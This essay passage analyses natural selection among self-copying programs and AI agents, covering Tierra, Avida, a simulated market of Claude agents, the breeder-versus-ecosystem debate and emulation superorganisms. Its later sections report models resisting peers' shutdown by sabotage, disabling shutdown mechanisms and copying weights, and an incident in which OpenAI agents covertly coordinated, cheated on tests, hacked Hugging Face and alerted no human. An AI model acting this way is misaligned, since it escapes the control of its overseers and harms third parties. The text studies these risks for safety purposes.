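Researchers have imitated one aspect of ownership in bacteria, and this alone changed which traits succeeded. Van Raay, Stolyar and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution with private resources reverses some changes from long-term evolution with public resources*, took bacteria from Lenski's experiment and grew them in separate droplets, each with its own food. A cell that eats slowly in a shared flask loses food to its neighbours, but in a droplet it can leave that food for its own descendants. The populations in droplets often evolved to take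 up glucose more slowly and produce more cells from the same amount. These bacteria competed poorly when they had to share food again.

Contracts could also change how the surplus is divided. The bacteria that release acetate get nothing for it and cannot stop others from eating it. A company that owned an AI model whose output another lineage needed could charge for access or refuse it. It might set the price so high that the other lineage's copies earned only enough to cover their running costs. The two lineages would then coexist, as they do in the flask, but one owner would collect the surplus from both.

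## Selection among self-copying programs and language-model agents

Computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors evolve in much the same way as the RNA and bacteria of the previous section. The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best-known early example, Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one type of program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. Its descendants competed for memory, which Ray compared to living space, and for processor time, which he compared to energy.

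The programs in Tierra had no task to perform. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selection was for fast copying, and programs became shorter because a short program takes less time to copy. The University of Delaware Messenger reported that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as their ancestor.

Some programs lost their copying instructions and became shorter. Ray had stopped programs from writing in each other's memory, but they could still run each other's instructions, so these "parasites" copied themselves using a neighbour's code. They needed less memory than their hosts and could multiply faster. When parasites became common, hosts became scarce and many parasites failed to find one, so the numbers of both rose and fell in cycles.

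Hosts then evolved defences. Immune hosts discarded the information about their size and location that a parasite needed. According to Ars Electronica, they then had to examine themselves again before each copy, which took extra computation. Some parasites evolved a way around this defence. Other hosts, called hyper-parasites, let a parasite use their code and then took over its processor time. Where they drove the parasites out, they left communities of nearly identical programs. Some of these programs came to depend on their neighbours to reproduce, and cheats then evolved to exploit the cooperation.

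A fast copier can therefore create conditions in which a slower one does better. In Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg's *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (2021), short parasites soon appeared among a different kind of copying program too. The copiers became shorter in response, but they also evolved a way to slow copying, which reduced the parasites' speed advantage.

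### Programs that compete for several resources

Avida, a later system, rewards programs for doing simple logical operations, such as outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1. A program that performs an operation gets extra energy and can copy itself sooner. In early experiments, the reward for an operation stayed the same no matter how many programs performed it. In 2002 Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria described a version in which programs used up the rewards, and stable communities of several types of program evolved.

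Chow, Wilke and colleagues used this version in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004) to test how resource supply affects the number of types. They provided nine resources, one for each operation, and varied the supply over six orders of magnitude. Every population had 3,000 programs, and each new program replaced a randomly chosen one. The ancestor could reproduce but not perform any of the operations.

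When resources were very scarce, performing the operations used more energy than it yielded, so no new type persisted. At intermediate supplies, up to six types coexisted. In one such community, each type used more of at least one resource than any other type, and a rare type could recover because its main resource was plentiful. When resources were very abundant, a single type took over because it copied itself fastest. It performed only the simplest operations, since these provided more than enough energy for the whole population.

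Only the 3,000 places were scarce at that point, so the result agrees with the principle of competitive exclusion. AI workers could be in the same position if customers wanted more routine work than all the available chips could do. The lineage that earned the most per chip from that work would then take every chip, even if customers also wanted other kinds of work. Niches help a less profitable lineage only if the leading lineage runs out of well-paid work before it runs out of chips.

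A community can also regain its variety after losing almost all of it. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) reports experiments in which researchers cut Avida populations down, sometimes to one program. In the long run, these populations averaged as many species as populations that had not been cut down, and they evolved to use the same resources. The species themselves kept changing, as in Chow and colleagues' experiments, where a new type occasionally displaced two older ones.

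The number of niches seems to depend more on the environment than on how many lineages the population starts with. As in Lenski's flasks, though, the new types all descend from the lineages that survived.

#### When slow copiers win

A program that copies itself quickly can still lose to a slower one if many of its copies don't work. Suppose a fast program makes 20 copies a day and a slow one makes 15. If errors ruin half of the fast program's copies but only a tenth of the slow one's, the fast program adds 10 working copies a day and the slow one adds 13.5. If errors ruined only a tenth as many of each program's copies, the fast program would add 19 and the slow one about 14.9, so the fast program would win.

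Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this effect in Avida in 2001 and called it "survival of the flattest". The name refers to a landscape of possible programs in which height represents fitness. A fast but fragile program is on a narrow peak, where most small changes reduce its fitness, while a robust program is on a lower but flatter peak, where most changes make little difference.

A computer can copy a model's weights without errors, so robustness does not matter when a company starts another copy. It could matter when people modify copies. If retraining for new jobs succeeds half the time with one model and nine times in ten with a slightly weaker one, the weaker model may leave more useful descendants.

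### Twenty agents in a simulated market

Tierra and Avida contain tiny programs that run in artificial worlds, while *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied selection among language-model agents doing paid work. Each population had 20 agents, which all used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before it starts a job. In each of 25 rounds, all 20 agents had to solve the same problem, multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

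Every agent started with 1,000 units of play money and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each incorrect answer. The other had no fine but charged one unit for every token an agent wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The researchers then removed it, chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had Claude rewrite the survivor's prompt to make a new agent.

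For comparison, the researchers ran populations without money. In each round they replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. This showed what rewriting and chance would do without selection. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind.

| | Fine for wrong answers | Charge for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first → last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
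| Tokens per answer, first → last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's final share | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Charging for tokens made the agents use fewer of them but left the agents nearly useless. Claude usually needed to write out its working to get these problems right, so prompts that discouraged writing also lowered accuracy. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. By the end, prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". When agents were fined for wrong answers, successful prompts included instructions to work step by step and check calculations.

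The change came from which prompts the researchers copied and which they discarded. The researchers never told the agents how the market worked or how well they had done, so no agent could have planned to save money by giving bad answers. Claude also had no information about which kinds of prompt were succeeding when it rewrote them.

Accuracy also rose in the runs without selection, from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but Claude may have tended to make prompts more elaborate when rewriting them, which could explain some of the improvement in the market with fines. This tendency cannot explain why accuracy fell in the token market.

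#### Why charging for tokens left one lineage

In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder. When the researchers fined wrong answers instead, the largest lineage made up less than half of the population on average.

Turnover explains part of the difference, since the token market had about 50 replacements per run and the other market about 19. But the runs without selection also had about 50 replacements, and they kept the most founding lineages, losing founders only by chance, as in the neutral drift described earlier. Something about the token market must therefore have made its replacements come from fewer lineages.

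Pilgrim and colleagues designed the two markets to produce different behaviour, not to isolate what determines the number of surviving lineages. But the payment rules suggest an explanation. Under the system of fines, an agent that always answers correctly makes 100 units a round, the maximum possible. Accurate agents from several lineages can therefore tie for the highest profit and all be parents.

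Accurate agents also rarely go bankrupt. An agent with 94% accuracy gains an average of 70 units a round after paying an average of 30 in fines. Once most agents are that accurate, few fail, so the better lineages have little opportunity to displace the rest. An agent can survive all 25 rounds with seven wrong answers if they are not too close together.

In the token market, an agent makes money only if it writes fewer than 100 tokens per answer. An agent that writes the initial average of 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. To last 25 rounds, an agent must average 140 tokens or fewer. Most founders probably wrote far more than that, so a few with unusually short answers supplied many of the replacements.

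Agents kept failing after this first wave of bankruptcies, because the average agent in the final round still wrote 160 tokens and lost 60 units. Each token saved also raised an agent's profit, which made ties for the highest profit less likely. Once one lineage held the five most profitable places, every replacement came from that lineage until an agent from another one got back into the top five.

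If this explanation is right, selection concentrates a population more when the typical worker earns less than it costs to run. The token market resembles the example of 64,000 contract-reviewing copies, where pay had fallen below hardware rent and operators were switching copies off. Less efficient lineages can survive for a long time when most agents earn more than they cost, but Malthusian competition removes that surplus.

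Halving the price of tokens could test the explanation. An agent that wrote 160 tokens would then make a profit of 20 units a round instead of a loss of 60, so more founding lineages should survive. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a different follow-up, a market that charges for tokens and also fines wrong answers.

#### What one model with different prompts cannot show

The 20 lineages in each run were lineages of instructions. Every agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the effective number of models was 1 throughout. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Claude would displace GPT or DeepSeek in a real market. Models differ in what they can do and how much hardware they need, and rewriting a prompt cannot change either.

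There was also only one kind of work. An agent that was bad at arithmetic could not switch to translation, and no customer would pay extra for careful answers while others wanted cheap ones. Two models competing for two kinds of work would be a much better test of whether designs can coexist.

The payment stayed at 100 units however many agents supplied the same service, whereas pay would fall in the contract-review example. Profitable agents could not buy hardware or start more copies. They gained descendants only when another agent went bankrupt, which kept every population at 20. The experiment can show which instructions survive under a payment rule, but not whether an early winner would use its profits to extend its lead.

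Real customers would probably also stop paying for answers that were wrong 90% of the time, but only where they could check the work. Pilgrim and colleagues note that in some fields checking is impossible or people don't do it, and that nearly every real operator has a reason to save tokens. The result is more relevant to research summaries that nobody reads closely than to code that has to pass tests.

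Other experiments with language-model agents suggest that the outcome depends on the model as well as the rules. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game where they could give resources to each other. After each of ten generations, the best-performing half survived and passed on advice to new agents. Cooperation increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those using GPT-4o. The study had no comparison group without selection, so Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that Claude tended to make strategies more cooperative when rewriting them, and GPT-4o less cooperative, regardless of selection.

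### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armed forces would select for selfish AIs. Selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, and Hendrycks thought AI systems would meet all three conditions. He argued that developers who gave their AIs more autonomy would outcompete more cautious ones, and that AIs that were good at gaining influence and avoiding replacement would spread.

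The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, whose growth laws appeared in an earlier section, and the AI researcher Luc Steels discussed selection among AIs in PNAS in April 2026. In the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they distinguish two settings. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide which AIs are good enough and control their reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection comes from an open environment, and human control erodes. They warn that selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs such as Ray's.

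A breeder decides which designs multiply, whether it uses one or several hundred. In an ecosystem, no company or government makes that decision, and the lineages that spread are those best at getting hardware and avoiding deletion.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that AI is firmly under the control of human breeders. He and Simon Friederich had already argued that what matters is who controls reproduction, and his essay for Human Progress uses the same criterion to distinguish farm animals from feral ones. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this criterion to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues had given as an example of AI development moving towards an ecosystem. Its coding agents rewrite themselves, and the more successful versions are more likely to become parents of new ones. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determine success,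 and that none of the agents reproduces on its own.

The biologist Paul Rainey, whose experiments with soil bacteria were described in the previous section, also sees little Darwinian reproduction in today's models. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he writes that developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate in a system that persists without having offspring. He treats AI lineages that do replicate as a separate possibility.

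#### Many owners choosing for themselves

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and thousands of users, hobbyists and companies choose which versions to keep. They think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Even if a developer trains a model to be docile, an advertising platform may favour versions that keep people watching, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacks.

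Boudry answers that most breeding has been decentralised. Thousands of people bred dogs for herding, hunting and company without a common plan, and this produced many kinds of dog. Several groups of breeders with different aims should make it less likely that all AIs will become the same. An AI bred for fraud is still dangerous, but in his view the danger comes from the breeder's intentions, not from blind evolution.

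Boudry is probably right that many developers will produce many variants, but they can still start from the same base models. A large share of new adaptations, for example, are built on Qwen.

Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment also falls between the two scenarios. People ran it and set the payment rules, so it meets Boudry's test for domestication. Yet the token market produced agents that gave wrong answers, which nobody had selected for. Traditional breeders were similarly surprised when they selected for one trait and got another with it. A company that looked only at its token bill might not notice the problem as quickly as a breeder who checked the answers, who would have seen it within a few rounds.

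#### Whether breeding for ability weakens control

Müller and colleagues see a basic difference between AI and farm animals. People bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which don't help an animal escape, but developers select AIs for intelligence, which could help the AIs deceive the people in charge. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the argument and adds that selection can produce harmful behaviour without great intelligence. For example, the rabies virus manipulates the animals it infects.

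Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have made them stronger for decades, and programs that easily beat the world champion are no harder to control than weak ones. He concludes that greater ability does not bring a desire for power unless someone builds that desire in or thousands of generations of blind selection favour it.

Chess programs are a limited comparison because they only choose chess moves. An agent with access to a company's files and servers has more ways to avoid control, whatever the cause of its behaviour. Boudry's point still matters, because we cannot infer from an AI's ability alone whether it will use that ability against its owner.

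*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) puts more weight on testing. It argues that as AI systems become more complicated, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that judging systems by their behaviour carries some risk, but replies that breeders have nearly always worked this way, since they selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics.

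Copying makes rare failures more serious than they were for dog breeders, because a flaw in a model is present in every copy, while a dog's bad temper affects one household. Suppose a model fails badly once in every million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but if 100 million copies each do one task a day, about 100 will fail badly every day.

#### Whether AIs could go feral

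Boudry agrees that AIs reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous, and he supports a ban on releasing them. He thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or because a criminal releases them. They would then be hard to eliminate, because the copies that survived each attempt would be those best able to resist it. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics.

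The two sides differ more about what would follow. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophic defeat for either side. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and defenders would have well-behaved AIs to help them. He thinks feral AIs could win permanently only if they improved too fast for anyone to respond.

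That comparison gives some reason to doubt that one escaped lineage would take over, but a virus writer has to design most improvements to a virus, whereas capable agents might find improvements for themselves. Parasites also depend on living hosts, while AI copies need hardware and electricity, which they may not always need people to supply. The PNAS paper predicts that an efficient self-copying system will sooner or later divert resources that people need.

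*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests in which the best models' success at setting up working copies of an AI on other computers rose steeply between model generations. Müller and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the transition to an ecosystem could be close, but acknowledge that the ability did not arise through evolution. The ability to copy does not establish that a lineage could keep paying for hardware, hide from its owners and pass on useful changes for many generations.

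Müller and colleagues argue that such uncertainty is a reason to act early, citing the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Boudry replies that the principle has often led governments to ignore the harm done by rejecting a useful technology, as when fear of radiation kept countries burning coal. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, but he rejects the claim that current AI is close to a "Wuhan moment", because the coronavirus had evolved for a long time in wild animals, while today's AIs have always been under human control.

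#### When a system becomes a lineage

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems would be more useful if regulators could measure it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five things:

- whether the system can start new copies without human approval
- whether changes to prompts, memories, tools or weights persist and pass to later copies
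- whether the system has ways to produce new variants
- whether something, such as profit or user engagement, makes some variants spread more than others
- whether it can reach outside resources, such as cloud computers

In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, new agents inherited prompts with changes, and profits determined which prompts spread. The researchers' software created every agent, and an agent's only tool was for submitting answers, so the evolving populations had no way to escape. Many commercial agents, by contrast, can use browsers and servers but can't pass on what they learn unless their operator saves it.

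Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and modified models, and to forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own. Such records would also let researchers calculate the effective number of active lineages, which nobody can do well from download counts and market shares.

Müller and colleagues go further and recommend that people keep the reproduction of AI systems under centralised control that is "absolute and complete", because any weaker control would select for AIs that could evade it. Such control is hard to reconcile with open-weight models. Whoever held it could also decide which companies' models were allowed to multiply, so preventing an uncontrolled ecosystem this way would concentrate a great deal of power over AI.

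## Whether copies of one model act as a bloc

If half of the world's AI workers were copies of one model and pursued a common aim, they would be one of the greatest powers in the world. Their shared origin would hardly matter if they instead worked for thousands of rival customers and treated each other as strangers. Writers on emulations disagree about which is more likely, and experiments and one large security incident now give some evidence about language models.

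### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour groups of related brain emulations whose members accept deletion whenever it serves the group.

Such a group could get more work from the same hardware. An em would have good and bad hours, as people do. The group could save it at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy afterwards. If an ordinary em works eight hours a day, deleting copies instead of letting them rest would triple the hardware's output. If that em also averages only 70% of its best pace, running only fresh copies would produce about 4.3 times as much as the ordinary em. For a longer job, one copy would learn the background, and the group would then save it and use duplicates for the separate parts of the job.

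Deletion also makes experiments practical. A group could teach a million copies in different ways, start the next generation from the best and delete the rest. It could also try changes to the em's software, although most would probably cause mental illness or other damage. Some discoveries would work only on that particular mind, so rivals would find it hard to catch up with a group that had long experimented on itself.

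The same methods could produce trustworthy workers. All copies of a saved state begin with the same motives, so the group could test some of them in staged situations and rely on the rest. Experience might later change a copy's values, but the group could delete each copy before that happened and replace it with a fresh one. Shulman thought a government could staff its army, police and civil service this way, with as many as one loyal copy for each of the other residents.

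People differ in how they would feel about deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that continuity of memory and character is what matters in survival. Someone who agrees might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as a copy saved the night before carries on. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of the philosophers who responded thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Other people would accept deletion for a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if another copy could take up her plans.

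When most ems earn only their running cost, a group with even a modest advantage can outbid them for hardware. Shulman therefore expected superorganisms to make up most of the em population in an unregulated market. A country could ban superorganisms, but it might then fall behind countries that didn't.

He gives the example of two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where whichever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. For ordinary people, a 90% chance of death is a strong reason not to strike. A superorganism could treat the loss like any other round of deletions and replace the lost copies on hardware built with the resources it captured, in which case mutual deterrence would fail.

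The example has only two powers, however. If there were a third, the winner would face it with a tenth of its former strength. Also, copies can be replaced quickly only if the hardware survives, and a superorganism that had lost most of its chip factories might take years to recover.

Shulman's argument about productivity also applies less well to language-model agents, because most of them already start each job from the same saved weights and end when the job is finished. Both Claude and DeepSeek work this way, so it gives neither an advantage over the other. The arguments about loyalty and joint action are more relevant, because they concern what a large number of copies might do.

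### Why identical copies might cooperate

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours an animal that helps a relative at its own expense. His rule is

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings and 1 for clones. Selection therefore favors helping a full sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses, but it favors helping a clone whenever the clone gains more than the helper loses.

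In the contract-review example, a lineage with central control would stop at 64,000 copies. Copies that own themselves could stop there without central control if they valued each other's earnings as much as their own. An extra copy would make $2 an hour but lower the price slightly, which would cost the other copies about $2 an hour in total, so they would see no gain in starting one. A copy that cared only about its own earnings would still start another. Shulman pointed out that a superorganism could limit its numbers like this without patents or courts, and spend the profit on further experiments.

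Identical copies may still compete with each other. The cells of a human body have almost the same genes, yet a tumour can start when a mutation lets one cell multiply at the body's expense. Hamilton's rule also describes traits that spread because they help relatives reproduce. Language models did not evolve this way, since companies decide which of them to copy. Relatedness in the rule is also relative to the rest of the population, so if every AI worker were a copy of the same model, helping another copy would not increase that model's share of the workforce.

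A completely selfish copy might cooperate with another copy because it expects the other to make the same choice. Suppose each of two copies can give the other an hour of computing time, which costs the giver $1 and is worth $3 to the receiver. If both give, each gains $2, and if neither gives, neither gains anything. The usual advice in game theory is to keep the hour, because that leaves a copy $1 better off whatever the other one does. But if both copies run the same calculation on the same information, they will reach the same answer, so either both give or neither does, and both copies prefer the outcome in which both give.

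The match need not be perfect. If the twin makes the same choice with probability q, a copy that gives can expect 3q − 1 dollars, and one that keeps the hour can expect 3(1 − q). Giving is better if q is above two-thirds. For any cost c and benefit b, the condition is

(2q − 1) × b > c

This is Hamilton's rule with 2q − 1 in place of relatedness. If the twin makes the same choice as the copy only half the time, q is ½ and the copy should never give.

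Some philosophers reject this reasoning, arguing that a copy's choice does not cause its twin's, so the copy should ignore the correlation and keep the hour. Others defend it, replying that copies which ignore the correlation will predictably end up with nothing.

Even if the reasoning is sound, it works best when the copies are in the same position. A copy facing deletion is not in the same position as its replacement, so it can't expect its sacrifice to be returned. The copies would have to agree before they knew which of them would make the sacrifice, or their creator could arrange it. Shulman notes that an em who cares only about her two future copies, and equally about each, has a reason to make them care about each other.

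### Hanson's reply

In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, though perhaps not much better. Two copies with identical aims can still disagree about the facts, misunderstand each other or do the same job twice. Large organisations need managers, budgets and rules even when everyone in them wants the same thing.

Hanson also doubted that copies could easily be kept identical in their values. He thought Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system could share with almost no effort. If values are instead mixed up with everything else a mind has learned, copies that adapt to different work will also develop different values, and detecting and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. A group that avoids this by constantly resetting its copies to one template loses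 much of what they learned on the job, which Hanson thought would greatly reduce innovation.

Hanson also suspected that making human minds much more loyal would make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly, because genes and cultures have already been shaping people to fit into loyal teams for a very long time.

Hanson's main evidence is that larger groups tend to be less united. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and a firm is more united than a nation. If ems made it easier to share values, Hanson would expect somewhat larger organisations, but he saw no reason for them to grow until one spanned the world. He thought property rights and contracts could provide most of the gains Shulman described. A later section discusses this argument.

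Hanson and Shulman agree more about deleting copies. In the Overcoming Bias post *Ems Like Alters?*, Hanson compares the copies in an em clan to the personalities of someone with multiple personality disorder. Therapists have commonly tried to eliminate the extra personalities, and the public accepts this even though each seems to have its own beliefs and memories. Hanson expects ems to adopt whatever attitude makes their clan most productive. If that means casually ending copies that are no longer useful, clans that accept this will displace the others.

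The members of such a clan accept deletion, which is one feature of a superorganism, but they need not share a plan. Copies of one lawyer could work for opposing clients and compete for the same promotion, and still not mind being deleted when their work is done.

### Models that think they are facing themselves

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether language models behave differently when they are told they are playing against themselves. Two models played a game of 20 rounds. In each round they received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player, and the contributor lost 0.2. If both players contributed everything, each got 16 points a round, compared with 10 if neither contributed.

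By the formula above, a selfish player should contribute if it thinks the other player will make the same choice more than 62.5% of the time. If players use twin reasoning, selfish ones should therefore contribute more when they think they face themselves, and those that already care about the common good should not contribute less.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers told each model in some games that it was playing "another AI agent", and in others, falsely, that its opponent was the same model. They also told the models to prioritise collective welfare or their own payoff, or gave no such instruction. The table shows how the false claim changed average contributions, in points per round. In the second version, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who their opponent was, and no longer asked for reasons.

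| | Both collective, first version | Both selfish, first version | Both collective, second version | Both selfish, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first version, selfish models became more generous, as twin reasoning predicts. But models told to serve the common good became less generous, which twin reasoning does not predict. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have become wary of an opponent as capable as themselves. In the second version, most of the changes were much smaller and some reversed, so the results depended heavily on the wording.

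Long and Teplica had four real copies of the same model play together. When Claude Sonnet 4 had the collective instruction, telling the copies that they were facing themselves raised contributions by up to 2.5 points. It raised contributions by a similar amount for selfish copies of Qwen3, lowered them for selfish copies of Llama 4, and made no significant difference for GPT-4o. The players were copies in every game, so the comparison measures the effect of telling them so. Games between four different models would be needed to show whether copies cooperate better than different models do.

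### Labels count for more than weights

An experiment with larger groups came closer to separating the two. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models. One task was to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, so no agent gained anything by supporting its own family.

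Agents from the same family tended to vote alike when every agent's family was visible, but no factions formed along family lines when agents could not see which family the others belonged to. Across the cooperative tasks, groups with visible labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

Del Giudice and colleagues then shuffled the labels, so that an agent running Qwen might appear, to itself and others, as a Gemma agent. They scored how closely the factions matched a given grouping, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. In elections with 12 agents from four equal families, the factions scored 0.23 against the false labels and 0.04 against the agents' true families. Factions also formed when colours replaced the family names.

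These results make it doubtful that copies naturally recognise and side with each other, though the models tested were fairly small and voting for a leader is an artificial task. The agents sided with others that carried the same label, which an operator can change or hide. Shared labels also made the whole group work less well. A company whose AI agents split into factions might find them harder to manage and less productive.

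Models' opinions of themselves also depend on which model they are told they are. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of two AI systems. On its public website, GPT-4o sorted the words in favour of GPT over Claude about 90% of the time. It did so 51% of the time through OpenAI's developer interface, where nothing told it what it was. The figure returned to 91% when the researchers added a line saying that the model was ChatGPT, and fell below 1% when the line said that it was Claude.

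Lehr and colleagues found similar preferences in evaluations of job candidates and AI technologies. If these preferences also affected purchases, a model that many companies used to choose suppliers could steer business towards its own developer. That would help the model's lineage spread even if the copies had no plan to do so. A customer could remove the bias, or make it favour a competitor, by changing one line of the prompt.

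Models may also protect each other for reasons other than a shared name. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight leading models acted to prevent another model's shutdown without being asked. They introduced errors into their work, disabled shutdown mechanisms and tried to copy the other model's weights elsewhere. They had information only about the other AI's existence and its behavior in earlier interactions. They protected even uncooperative peers, but protected cooperative ones more often, in up to 99% of cases. If past cooperation matters this much, a bloc could include models from several companies and leave out some copies of the same model.

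### Copies of one model in different jobs

Shulman's method of keeping copies loyal assumes that their values change gradually, through experience. With language models, the job itself can affect their values from the start. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life in a certain country or receiving a million dollars. They posed the same choices while the models were writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and also when the models had no task.

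The broad order of preferences hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. On average across the models, however, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate at which a model traded one for the other was about 2.5 times the lowest across settings. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post.

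Deleting a copy removes what it has learned, but its replacement in the same job will face the same context. A group that tested its copies' loyalty in one setting could therefore be wrong about how they would behave in another. This supports Hanson's doubt that values can be separated from the rest of a mind. But Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences change or the models adapt their answers to what the reader seems to expect. Copies could also act together on large questions, where their preferences are stable, while disagreeing about smaller ones.

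### Agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

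OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and within days agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but very few held back, and none tried to alert a human.

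Some of the agents' behaviour resembled a superorganism's. Agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and those near the end of their allotted computing time passed their notes to others. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help what they called the "collective". Other agents recruited them for these experiments, sometimes with considerable pressure.

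The agents often gave up little, though. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. In Hamilton's terms, c was close to zero and b was large, so even a slight concern for others would have been enough to motivate the sacrifice. One agent that had proposed a risky experiment cancelled its own attempt because it risked failing its task.

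Much of the cooperation also came from the agents facing the same problem. An AI analysis looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and allowed for several motives per agent. It found that 97 were interested in how the scoring worked, while 21 mentioned helping their peers. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which might have carried over. Wijk and colleagues, who relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, warn that they may have missed mistakes.

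The incident reveals little about whether identical copies are especially inclined to act together. About 95% of the participants were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The Sol copies joined in too, so participants didn't all need to have the same weights. But both models came from OpenAI, and there was no similar group of unrelated models for comparison.

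Hanson's point about coordination fits the incident well. The agents had much the same goal, yet they duplicated work, ignored each other's requests to wait and overwrote shared files. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Even with a shared aim, they needed rules and proof of identity, much as people in a large organisation do.

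### Whose bloc it would be

A bloc of copies could serve the copies themselves, the company that trained them, or whoever runs them. Suppose a million copies of one model work for four customers, each with an equal share. If every copy does what its customer wants, the effective number of controllers is 4. If the copies secretly coordinate, or if the developer has trained them to favour its own interests, the number is 1. Counting by model gives 1 in all three cases, even when the four customers are in control.

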